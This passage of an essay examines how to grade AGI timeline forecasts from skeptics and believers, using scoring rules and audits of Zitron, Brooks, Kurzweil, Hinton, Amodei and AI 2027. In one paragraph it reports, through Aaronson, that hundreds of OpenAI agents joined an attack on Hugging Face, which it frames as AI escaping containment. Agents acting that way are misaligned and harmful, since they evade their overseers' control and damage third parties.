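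Other skeptics object to the numbers themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn governments about speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They are writing about the chance that AI destroys humanity, but much the same worry applies to dates. An insurer can estimate how many of ten thousand drivers will crash this year because it has records of a *reference class* of similar drivers. AGI forecasters have no reference class, because nobody has records of similar planets that built AGI. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point when he says people would need to have watched a thousand Earths to know how soon AGI follows a computer's victory at Go.

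Lunt finds false precision in *AI 2027*. Its forecasters had to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that codes better than any human to AI that does research better than any human. They considered four possibilities and gave them probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. Lunt thinks these are suspiciously close to four equal shares, and that building a long calculation on such guesses makes it seem far more reliable than it is. But spreading probability almost evenly is a reasonable way to express ignorance. The problem is that readers can mistake the final date for a finding, which a plain warning beside it would help prevent.

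A forecaster who distrusts a single number can record a range. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several reference classes for the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 and got answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A range that wide supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say, but it still excludes an even chance. Ranges for arrival dates can be scored too. If a skeptic gives AGI a 2% to 20% chance of arriving by 2035, her log score will be between 1.6 and 3.9 if it arrives and between 0.02 and 0.22 if it doesn't.

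Someone who has no idea when AGI will arrive can still make a forecast. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compares waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that shows the 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls. If each roll stood for a year, the player could never say in which year the 1 would come up, but he could say there was a 40% chance of it coming up within ten years. A skeptic may answer that we know how many sides the die has, but nobody knows the chance of AGI arriving in a given year. He would then have to give a range for that chance.

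The most radical objection is that a guess may be worse than no guess. In a forum debate, one skeptic put the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05%, then called all such guesses, including that one, nearly worthless and possibly harmful. The skeptic gave a number only because there seemed to be no other way to join the conversation, and felt that talk of probabilities was crowding out the technical questions. Yudkowsky partly sympathizes, since he too thinks that saying "I don't know" is better than being confidently wrong.

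Another participant replied that if nobody can predict technology five years ahead, nobody can be nearly certain that AGI is far away. That seems right. A skeptic might have a separate reason for a figure as low as 1 in 2,000, but that reason would itself be a basis for forecasting.

People also have to act before the argument is over. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Yudkowsky, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that if we had already spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, everyone would start thinking about it today. Believers and skeptics disagree about whether recent AI progress is like spotting the ship.

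Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived within ten years. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 5%. A government that declines is acting as though the chance were lower, unless it doubts that the preparations would work. Its officials are relying on an estimate even if they never state one, and nobody can question that estimate until they write it down.

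### What people gain by naming a date

Academic researchers have had reason to keep quiet about the future. AAAI recounts that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and that other computer scientists came to distrust it. Even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky describes the same habit more critically, as saying whatever will dampen the hype and win applause.

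Company heads have the opposite incentive. deBoer points out that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has an enormous personal and financial stake in investors' belief that AGI will come soon. AAAI's report mentions a related suspicion that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work seem more important and to distract people from harms they are already causing, but it also expresses doubt that a company benefits from telling people its product could end humanity.

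Skeptics can benefit from attention too. deBoer admits that he offered his bet partly to get "a little juice", and complains that nobody takes skepticism seriously without a bet. His impression is that commentators who expect AI to transform human life soon far outnumber the handful of well-known skeptics. He hasn't counted them, but by AI Impacts' reasoning we would expect a similar imbalance even if opinion were evenly divided. Naming 2029 attracts attention now, though the forecaster may be embarrassed in three years, whereas someone who names 2070 gets little attention and may not live to be proved right.

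## Why are undated skeptical claims hard to grade afterwards?

Suppose AGI arrives in 2029, and a grader wants to compare a skeptic who had said "not any time soon" with a believer who had put 50% on AGI by the end of 2030. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires a probability from each of them. The skeptic never gave one, so the grader has to choose it for him.

| What the grader takes "not soon" to mean | Ratio if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 | Ratio if it doesn't |
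|---|---|---|
| 1% by 2030 | 50 for the believer | 2.0 for the skeptic |
| 10% by 2030 | 5 for the believer | 1.8 for the skeptic |
| 30% by 2030 | 1.7 for the believer | 1.4 for the skeptic |

All three readings fit the skeptic's words, so the verdict depends on which one the grader chooses. If the AI arrives, a reader who had found the two people equally credible should be 98% confident in the believer on the first reading, but only about 63% confident on the last.

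If 2030 ends without AGI, the interpretation of "not soon" matters much less, because the ratio varies only between 1.4 and 2.0. An undated "not soon" is therefore hardest to grade after AGI arrives, when people will most want to grade it.

A grader who can't choose between readings can average their probabilities. If the skeptic seems equally likely to have meant 1% or 30%, the skeptic in effect gave AGI a 15.5% chance, and its arrival would favor the believer by 3.2 to 1. (Averaging the two ratios instead would give about 26 to 1, almost entirely because of the 1% reading.) The 3.2 to 1 ratio may be the fairest single number available, but it depends heavily on which readings the grader thought of.

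### "Never" and "not by this method"

A claim that AI will never do something can be proven wrong at any time, but it can never be confirmed. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania points to a long record of people saying that AI will never do some task, after which it does. That record is real, but a list of settled "never" claims would contain only failures even if most such claims were true, because the true ones stay open forever. Suppose people named a hundred things in 2015 that AI would never do, and it has since done thirty of them. All thirty settled claims were wrong, but the fair failure rate so far is thirty out of a hundred, which could still rise as AI does more of the remaining seventy.

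Believers who say that AGI will come eventually make the opposite kind of claim. Such claims can be proved right on any day but never proved wrong, so any that are settled will have been correct.

LeCun's claim that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence raises a different problem, because graders will have to agree on what still counts as a language model. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress. Companies pretrain a network to predict huge amounts of text, then reward it for succeeding at tasks (reinforcement learning). They also let it compute for longer before it answers, and add software that helps it work through long jobs.

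If AGI comes from a system that combines all four, a believer will say that a language model achieved it. A skeptic from 2023 may answer that "scaling up language models" used to mean bigger networks and more text, and that the other three were the new ideas he had said were missing. Both could quote his original sentence. He could have prevented the argument by naming the ingredient he thought insufficient, for example "no system whose abilities come mainly from predicting text".

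A skeptic may also change their mind about how long it would take to find a new method. One commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, had relied on the idea that nobody could predict this. That changed after the commenter considered that AI companies are content to scale for now, but could all start looking for a new method at once if scaling stopped working.

### When the bar moves

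People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Computer scientists call this the "AI effect". In September 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that they ever doubted AI could do the latest remarkable thing, name something it can't yet do as the real test, and then do the same again when it passes.

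Aaronson recalls that around 2006, he and other skeptics said an AI takeover was implausible, partly because clear warnings would come first. Examples included AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving the Millennium Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. He thinks both warnings have now come. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the software site Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Problem that September.

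He is recalling those conversations after twenty years and may misremember them, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their own forecasts after two weeks. Still, his account deserves more weight than most such memories because he admits that he was one of the skeptics and was wrong.

Skeptics can reply that many of the old tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could only play chess, so Hofstadter's test was wrong and it would have been silly to hold anyone to it. The order in which machines acquire abilities has surprised people in the other direction too. One of Yudkowsky's panelists named unloading a dishwasher as a job beyond AI for the next two years, and Aaronson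 still has to unload his.

A skeptic may therefore replace a test, but his original forecast should stay on his record. Suppose he says that AI has a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by 2027 if AGI is near, and a 5% chance if AGI is far off. If AI then solves one, his odds that AGI is near should rise twelvefold. He could answer that such problems don't require anything close to AGI, and raise the 5% to 40%. His odds would then rise by a factor of only 1.5. The revision may well be right, but it implies that his original 5% was a mistake, and a grader should count it as one.

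Believers also change the standard for judging their claims. Digital Liturgies' *About that viral AI article* quotes deBoer's complaint about a "constant two-step", in which enthusiasts make enormous claims about AI, then ask everyone to be realistic when somebody points out how limited today's tools are.

### When the safe answer is "no change"

Alexander's 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* describes a security guard in a building that burglars almost never enter. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would do equally well.

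A commentator who dismisses every AI announcement can build up a similar record without knowing anything about AI. Suppose he dismisses fifty products that are each claimed to be world-changing, and each has an independent 2% chance of changing the world. He can expect to be right about forty-nine of them, and he has a 36% chance of being right about all fifty. Somebody who believed every announcement would catch every real breakthrough, also without knowing anything about AI. To show skill, a skeptic has to say in advance which few announcements are exceptions, or at least give them a higher probability than the rest.

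*Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, a review of Alexander's forecasts for that year, concludes that when forecasters write their own questions, a reviewer has to examine their reasoning as well as their scores.

The safe prediction, that little would change, has held up well for the economy. Hanania separates the claim that AI would improve very fast, which he thinks has clearly come true, from the claim that it would transform the world. On the second claim, he asks where the growth and the job losses are. But Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also expected most of the economy to carry on roughly as normal for a while. A skeptic and a believer could both have predicted the quiet economy of 2026, so it is weak evidence for choosing between their views.

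### "Pure fantasy"

Todd writes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus's reply gives no probability and doesn't specify which part of Schmidt's forecast he rejected. He may have been denying that AI would solve major open problems by Schmidt's date, that language models could ever solve them, or only that Schmidt had good grounds for saying so. The last objection could be right even if everything Schmidt predicted has happened, because Schmidt could have guessed correctly by luck. A grader would also need Schmidt's exact wording and deadline, since Marcus can only have denied what Schmidt claimed.

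In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with some quantity growing without limit. According to Aaronson's summary, it can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force, but the case without one is still open. Todd says that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important problems.

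Much of this still needs checking. OpenAI's model has apparently verified the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every logical step. A gap in the reasoning is therefore unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the real problem. Aaronson doubts that any human has yet read and understood the 166-page solution, and Todd says that validation could take several years. According to TNW, OpenAI cautioned that the October results without a formal proof could contain errors.

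The mathematicians also disagree about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University has given an account of his own role and that of Levent Alpöge of Anthropic that differs substantially from OpenAI's. Everyone accepts that the work built on an approach that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, pioneered. If Schmidt was predicting what AI would do without human help, a grader needs to know how that dispute ends.

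Many AI researchers shared Marcus's skepticism. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". If the proof stands, his log score on that question is 2.7. Marcus would get the same score if "pure fantasy" meant a 7% chance, and 6.9 if it meant one in a thousand. Because he didn't give a probability, the size of his error would depend on the one the grader chose for him. That error would be about mathematics, and his separate claim that AGI won't arrive this decade is still open.

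### Dan Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm, hosts a podcast and writes a long, angry newsletter about the technology industry. In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, choosing him as the most widely cited AI skeptic he had seen. Luu collected statements about the future from Zitron's posts and talks and compared them with what happened, leaving out claims he considered nonsensical or already false when Zitron made them. The list may be incomplete, because Luu describes it as the predictions "that I saw".

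Luu examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $165 billion in 2024 and $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $47 billion to $83 billion over the same two years. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew throughout. Luu admits that somebody could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, but he rejects this as contrary to the spirit of the claim. He also finds that Zitron's evidence for Meta's decline was an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's traffic, which Meta's own figures contradict.

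Other claims were easier to grade because they included a price or a date. Michael Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, quotes Luu's entry on Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Zitron thought Cursor would be sold in a fire sale and that even a price of $10 billion was implausible. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion. Somebody also asked Zitron when the AI bubble would pop, and he answered "No later than Q2 2026".

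That answer has a date, but the event still needs a definition. Zitron had defined it in *AI Bubble 2027* (2025), an issue of his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, where he also admitted he was hesitant to give timelines. He said the bubble would burst through a series of events that made big technology companies pull back, dried up investment, and left AI companies unable to raise money, go public or find a buyer. By that definition, it had not burst by the end of June 2026. SpaceX bought Cursor that month, and Anthropic later went public.

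The larger claim is still unsettled. AI stocks fell in November 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Ed Zitron Calls Anthropic IPO ‘Exit Liquidity’* reports that Zitron expected them to keep falling but didn't know how far. If a crash comes in 2027, he can say that only the timing was off, which is one of the excuses on Tetlock's list.

Luu found incorrect predictions by Zitron up to November 2025. After that, he says, most of the predictions he saw were either impossible to refute or not yet due. Zitron may have become more careful, or just vaguer. Nick Heer's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (2026) mentions Zitron's recent estimate to Vanity Fair that language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry without "all of the insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, according to Todd. That doesn't refute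 Zitron's estimate, because nobody can observe the industry without its financing.

Luu reads some statements more harshly. In December 2024 Zitron said that AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu combines these claims to conclude that, by Zitron's account, AI had not improved since December 2023, though he grants that Zitron often contradicts himself and has recently admitted limited progress. In IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, Zitron repeats the claim about the past year but then says the models might be better at coding. He could mean AI's value to businesses rather than its capabilities, and a charitable grader would at least consider that reading.

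Luu says he has never been strongly for or against the idea of AI progress. In 2022 he found that well-known futurists had mostly been wrong, and since 2015 he has argued that people underestimate AI's ability to take over jobs. His only stake in AI companies is through index funds and some early investments that hold less AI than usual. He failed an interview at an AI company years ago. None of this suggests a strong motive to attack Zitron, but Luu alone chose, interpreted and graded the claims, and he plainly has a low opinion of Zitron.

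Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu directly. Heer reports that when Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in the two years since. He does claim one success. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*, he recalls warning in September 2024 that AI companies were selling at a massive loss and would at some point have to raise prices, forcing their customers to do the same. He told IT Brew that business customers moved in spring 2026 to paying for what they use, and that some went from a couple of hundred dollars per employee to as much as $3,000. If that is right, he was right about the direction, although a price rise in almost any year would have fit "at some point".

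A commenter whom Tsai quotes thinks Zitron is broadly right that AI companies' revenue won't cover their commitments and that managers push AI on staff without understanding it. But The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* argues that two of his older claims, that companies weren't using AI and that AI wouldn't get more efficient, no longer hold. It adds that he now offers fraud as one explanation.

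Nearly all of these claims concern companies and money. Meta's revenue has no bearing on when AGI will arrive, and a stock market crash wouldn't prove it is far away. The audit is a reason to distrust Zitron's business forecasts, but it provides little evidence about Tom, LeCun or anyone else who doubts AGI on technical grounds. Heer himself thinks the press could find far more sober and accurate critics of AI.

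### Rules for a fair audit

An auditor should choose forecasters by a rule that doesn't depend on their accuracy. In his review of futurists, Luu took his first group from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and everyone in that group had a poor record. He then added, from memory, people with better records, and warned that this could introduce bias. Audits of believers have the same problem. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* openly focuses on the negative side of Yudkowsky's record, because newcomers to his community tended not to know about it. That purpose is legitimate, but a list of someone's worst forecasts can't show how often he was right.

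The auditor also needs everything the person wrote on the subject, including the dull and correct parts. Language models make it practical to review that much writing. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Kai Magnus, 2026) covers an archive of more than 3,000 posts and 500 newsletters. Magnus is an AI assistant belonging to the man it graded, a conflict of interest disclosed at the top of the article.

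Several people should interpret the claims separately, each writing down an event, a date and a probability for every claim before looking up what happened. They will still be influenced by what they already know about AI, but they won't be able to adjust a reading after seeing the figures. Suppose a believer gave an event a 50% chance by some date, and three readers take a skeptic's "not soon" to mean 5%, 20% and 40%. If the event happens by that date, the result favors the believer by 10, 2.5 or 1.25 to 1, and the auditor should publish all three ratios. With only one grader, this spread would not be visible. For *Hall of Fame*, Andrej Karpathy had a language model grade ten-year-old comments from the forum Hacker News. Using the same grader for every commenter makes the comparison more even, but any bias in that grader affects the whole ranking.

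The auditor should then score each claim on both a strict and a charitable reading. The table gives rough scores of this kind for six of Zitron's claims. His critics picked most of the six, so the scores don't measure his overall accuracy.

| Claim | Strict reading | Charitable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" | It will soon shrink: wrong | It will decline eventually: open |
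| Cursor won't fetch even $10 billion | Wrong | Wrong |
| The bubble will pop by mid-2026 | Wrong | It will pop, but later: open |
| Models are the same as a year ago | No better at any task: wrong | No more useful to most businesses: disputed |
| AI is really a $30 billion industry | Revenue will be about that: wrong so far | True without the financing: impossible to check |
| AI companies will have to raise prices | Customers will do the same: open | Prices will go up: right, by his account |

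On the strict reading, five of his six claims are misses and one is still open. On the charitable reading, one is a miss, one is a success, and four can't be settled yet, and perhaps never will be.

Believers should get the same treatment. Aaronson writes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the forecasts of "doomers", Yudkowsky included, have been wrong "nearly without exception". They can't both be right about the whole record, and neither gives a list of forecasts that readers could check. In IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’*, Zitron objects to the industry's promise of profits by 2030 because the date is just far enough away that nobody can check it. Luu makes much the same objection to Zitron's later predictions.

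Skeptics and optimists should also get the same allowance for timing. Todd says that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months. That gives the leaders up to three times as long as they predicted. Zitron apparently gave his mid-2026 date for the bubble in November 2025, about seven months ahead. With the same allowance, he would have until about August 2027.

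## How have people on each side who named dates fared?

A list of missed AI deadlines can include only people who gave deadlines. Someone who said in 1965 that thinking machines were a long way off had a good record for the next sixty years, but nobody counts it because he named no year to check. The people on such lists took a risk that vaguer commentators avoided. A long list of believers' failures therefore doesn't show that believers forecast worse than skeptics.

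Some lists also leave out the successes. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a searchable website, has only two labels for its entries, "Closed (falsified)" and "Open", so a forecast that came true would have no label. Every closed entry from its first six decades is by someone who expected something too early. The oldest is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave computers ten years to win the world chess championship. (It took 39.)

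The site's compilers also treat hedged statements as certainties. I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score, wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. If he meant 55%, his log score is 0.80, only slightly worse than the 0.69 he would have got for saying 50%. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, supposedly said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, though he later said he had been misquoted. The compilers gave both entries the same label. They also gave it to a 2015 remark, filed under AGI, in which Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, said his team was working to make sure his eleven-year-old son wouldn't need a driver's licence.

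In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded twelve predictions that had come due by the end of 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress. She notes a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive. Only one of the twelve included a probability, a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Problem during 2025. Taylor correctly marked it false, but 60% forecasts should fail two times in five.

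### The database of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to collect AI dates systematically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group worried about advanced AI, searched the literature back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year. If the author gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the author gave a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the author meant a range or a deadline.

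Predictions that AI was about twenty years away were the most common. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 also tended to put AI about twenty years away. One popular explanation is that a date twenty years off is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass him during his career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

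Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts found large differences between groups of forecasters in the same collection of predictions. The collection also left out some skeptics' dates.

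The resemblance to past failures is weaker evidence than it looks. AGI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction due by then had to be wrong, and only fairly short-range predictions from earlier decades were due by then. People in the 1960s and 1970s also liked dates about twenty years away, but that doesn't show the next such date will be wrong, because if AGI does arrive, somebody will have predicted it twenty years beforehand.

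Their explanation of why experts should find this task hard has held up better. Experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback, and people who forecast the arrival of AI had never received any. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", which mostly takes work and money, from progress that needs a new idea. Project managers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Many AI forecasters assumed without argument that only grind remained.

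### Simon, Hinton and Kurzweil

In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work a man can do". This is clearer than many modern forecasts, because "any work" includes all physical work and is so demanding that nobody could pretend it had happened. No machine can do this in 2026, so Simon was at least 41 years too early. He gave no probability, so his forecast has no single log score. The penalty would be 0.92 if he was 60% sure and 4.6 if he was 99% sure.

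Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later avoided dates, named some when he was young. In 2001 he guessed that an AI able to improve itself would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This had not happened by 2010, which the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives as his deadline, or by 2020, when his range ended.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than them within five years. Graders have treated this as two claims, one about how well machines would read scans and one about jobs. The archive's compilers call the prediction wrong because the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejects the claim about ability too, writing in his January 2025 scorecard that deep learning wasn't better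 than radiologists after five years and still wasn't, because radiologists use causal reasoning to make sense of anomalies.

Hinton explained his mistake in an interview in June 2026, which the conservative opinion site Townhall (2026) quotes at length. He had expected that if AI helped radiologists read scans faster, hospitals would need fewer of them. Instead, scans became cheaper and doctors ordered more. If each radiologist reads twice as many scans but doctors also order twice as many, a hospital needs the same number of radiologists. Hinton had also based his view of the whole profession on one former student, a radiologist who only interpreted scans and had chosen the job because he didn't much like people.

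Hinton still thinks AI is taking over that part of the work, and says US regulators have approved around a hundred systems for it. He has withdrawn his claim about jobs but kept much of his claim about ability, with a later date. Tetlock lists "only the timing was off" as an excuse, but Hinton also named two specific errors in his reasoning, which few of Tetlock's experts did.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has made so many dated predictions that several people have calculated his accuracy, and their results vary widely. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions that he had made in the 1990s for 2009, and called 127 of them, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong graded his predictions for 2009 and found fewer than half of them true or mostly true. Another group of volunteers graded his predictions for 2019 and found about a quarter true or mostly true. Dan Luu,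 in the review of futurists mentioned earlier, put Kurzweil's accuracy below 10%.

Part of the gap comes from Kurzweil grading himself. The graders also used different sets of predictions, and those for 2019 were made further in advance. They had to decide how to split long passages into separate claims and whether to give credit for predictions that partly came true. For example, one entry in the archive quotes Kurzweil as predicting in 1999 that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would roughly match the brain's computing power and that computers would routinely pass the Turing test. A grader who splits the entry could accept the hardware claim and reject the Turing test claim, for a score of 50%, but the archive's compilers count the whole passage as one failure.

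They may also have the wrong year for Kurzweil's Turing test prediction. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling 2029 one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions, which conflicts with his having also predicted 2019, unless he had an easier version of the test in mind for the earlier date.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar mistake about machines. In 1988 he said that exponential growth would give computers humanlike abilities by around 2010, assuming that faster computers were all that was needed. According to the archive, computers did get faster about as he expected, but the abilities didn't follow.

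### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. The deadline passed that September. Taylor marked the claim "False in the relevant sense" and objected that counting lines of code doesn't measure anything relevant. In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

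They could both be right about their own measure. If an AI writes 900 lines of code at a company and the engineers write 100, the AI has written 90% of the code. But if 600 of the AI's lines are in scripts that somebody runs once and deletes, it has written only 75% of the code that the company keeps. The AI's share of the useful work might be smaller still if the engineers' 100 lines were the hard part. A figure for one AI company is also weak evidence of how much code AI writes at banks or hospitals.

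Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant or how to count it. "The code" most naturally means code in general, and nobody has shown that AI was writing 90% of that by September 2025, so Taylor's verdict seems fair. But she also chose her measure after the deadline, and Amodei would have prevented the argument by adding a sentence in March to define his.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a much more detailed forecast, with numbers for AI companies' revenue, computing power and test scores, and descriptions of how people would be using AI. In early 2026 its forecasters compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

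The figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The forecasters preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gives 58% to 66%. They deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method, since they had an obvious interest in a good grade.

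| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The largest miss in the table is SWE-bench. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out. The forecasters predicted a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5, which they call surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, called the same forecast "remarkably close". It cited 80% for the model that the forecasters score at 74.5%, and 82% for a newer one that September. The higher figures apparently come from a setup that lets the model make several attempts and submit the best. As with ARC-AGI-3, the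 forecast's grade depends on test conditions it didn't specify.

The forecasters also found a mistake in their graph of how METR's time horizons would grow. Progress was at 66% of the pace of the curve they published, but 104% of the pace of the curve their model should have produced. Critics could fairly judge them by the published curve.

One of their predictions shows the value of settling exceptions in advance. They wrote that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. A footnote in the scenario excluded incidents that users caused on purpose. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the forecasters list this as a possible counterexample because users had provoked only part of its behavior. Since the footnote was written before the incident, readers can see that the forecasters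 didn't invent the exception afterwards.

In the scenario, AI's takeoff from automating all coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication, in January 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in December 2027. The forecasters put it in mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By August 2026 they had reportedly raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%, and AI Futures Project subtitled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All of these dates assume that the pace of progress people can measure now will hold through stages nobody has seen.

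*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the eight major predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader also wrote down what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few graders on either side have done.

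### Rodney Brooks's list

Brooks has kept the most thorough record of any skeptic. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050. He wrote that it was easy to make wild claims about AI because nobody took responsibility for being right or wrong.

Brooks used three kinds of date. "NET 2032" means no earlier than 2032, "BY 2031" means by 2031, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. He attached no probabilities to them. When he started marking the list, he explained that a NET 2019 prediction counts as correct if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2018.

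NET 2032 is therefore correct if the event happens in 2033, in 2090 or never, and wrong only if it happens before 2032. The original tables contain 53 dates, of which 36 are NET, 10 are BY, 6 are NIML and one has no label. Someone who believed that nothing on the list would ever happen would score perfectly on the 42 NET and NIML dates, so a high percentage of correct answers doesn't show much skill by itself.

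Brooks predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and he recalls people taking offence at his pessimism. The highest quarterly share was 10.5%, in late 2025, when buyers were rushing to claim a tax credit before it ended. The prediction counts as correct, but Brooks now calls it "wildly optimistic".

The "no earlier than" (NET) dates deserve credit where other people confidently predicted the opposite. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviews twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true. If an executive gave a service an 80% chance of arriving by some year and Brooks gave it 10%, its failure to arrive by then favors Brooks's forecast by 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1. Brooks picked the executives himself, but both sides were answering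 much the same question, which is rare in this subject.

The BY dates are a harder test of his forecasts because they require something to happen, and several were too early. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing didn't do so until 2024. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused their flights. He also thinks his date of 2031 for a major city to ban human drivers from a large area is "in grave danger". Although some people thought he was a pessimist, he says he was a little too optimistic overall.

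### Hemming and hawing

One NET prediction looks like a failure in the other direction. Brooks said that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. By January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. Rather than mark the prediction wrong, he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but differ from what everyone had expected.

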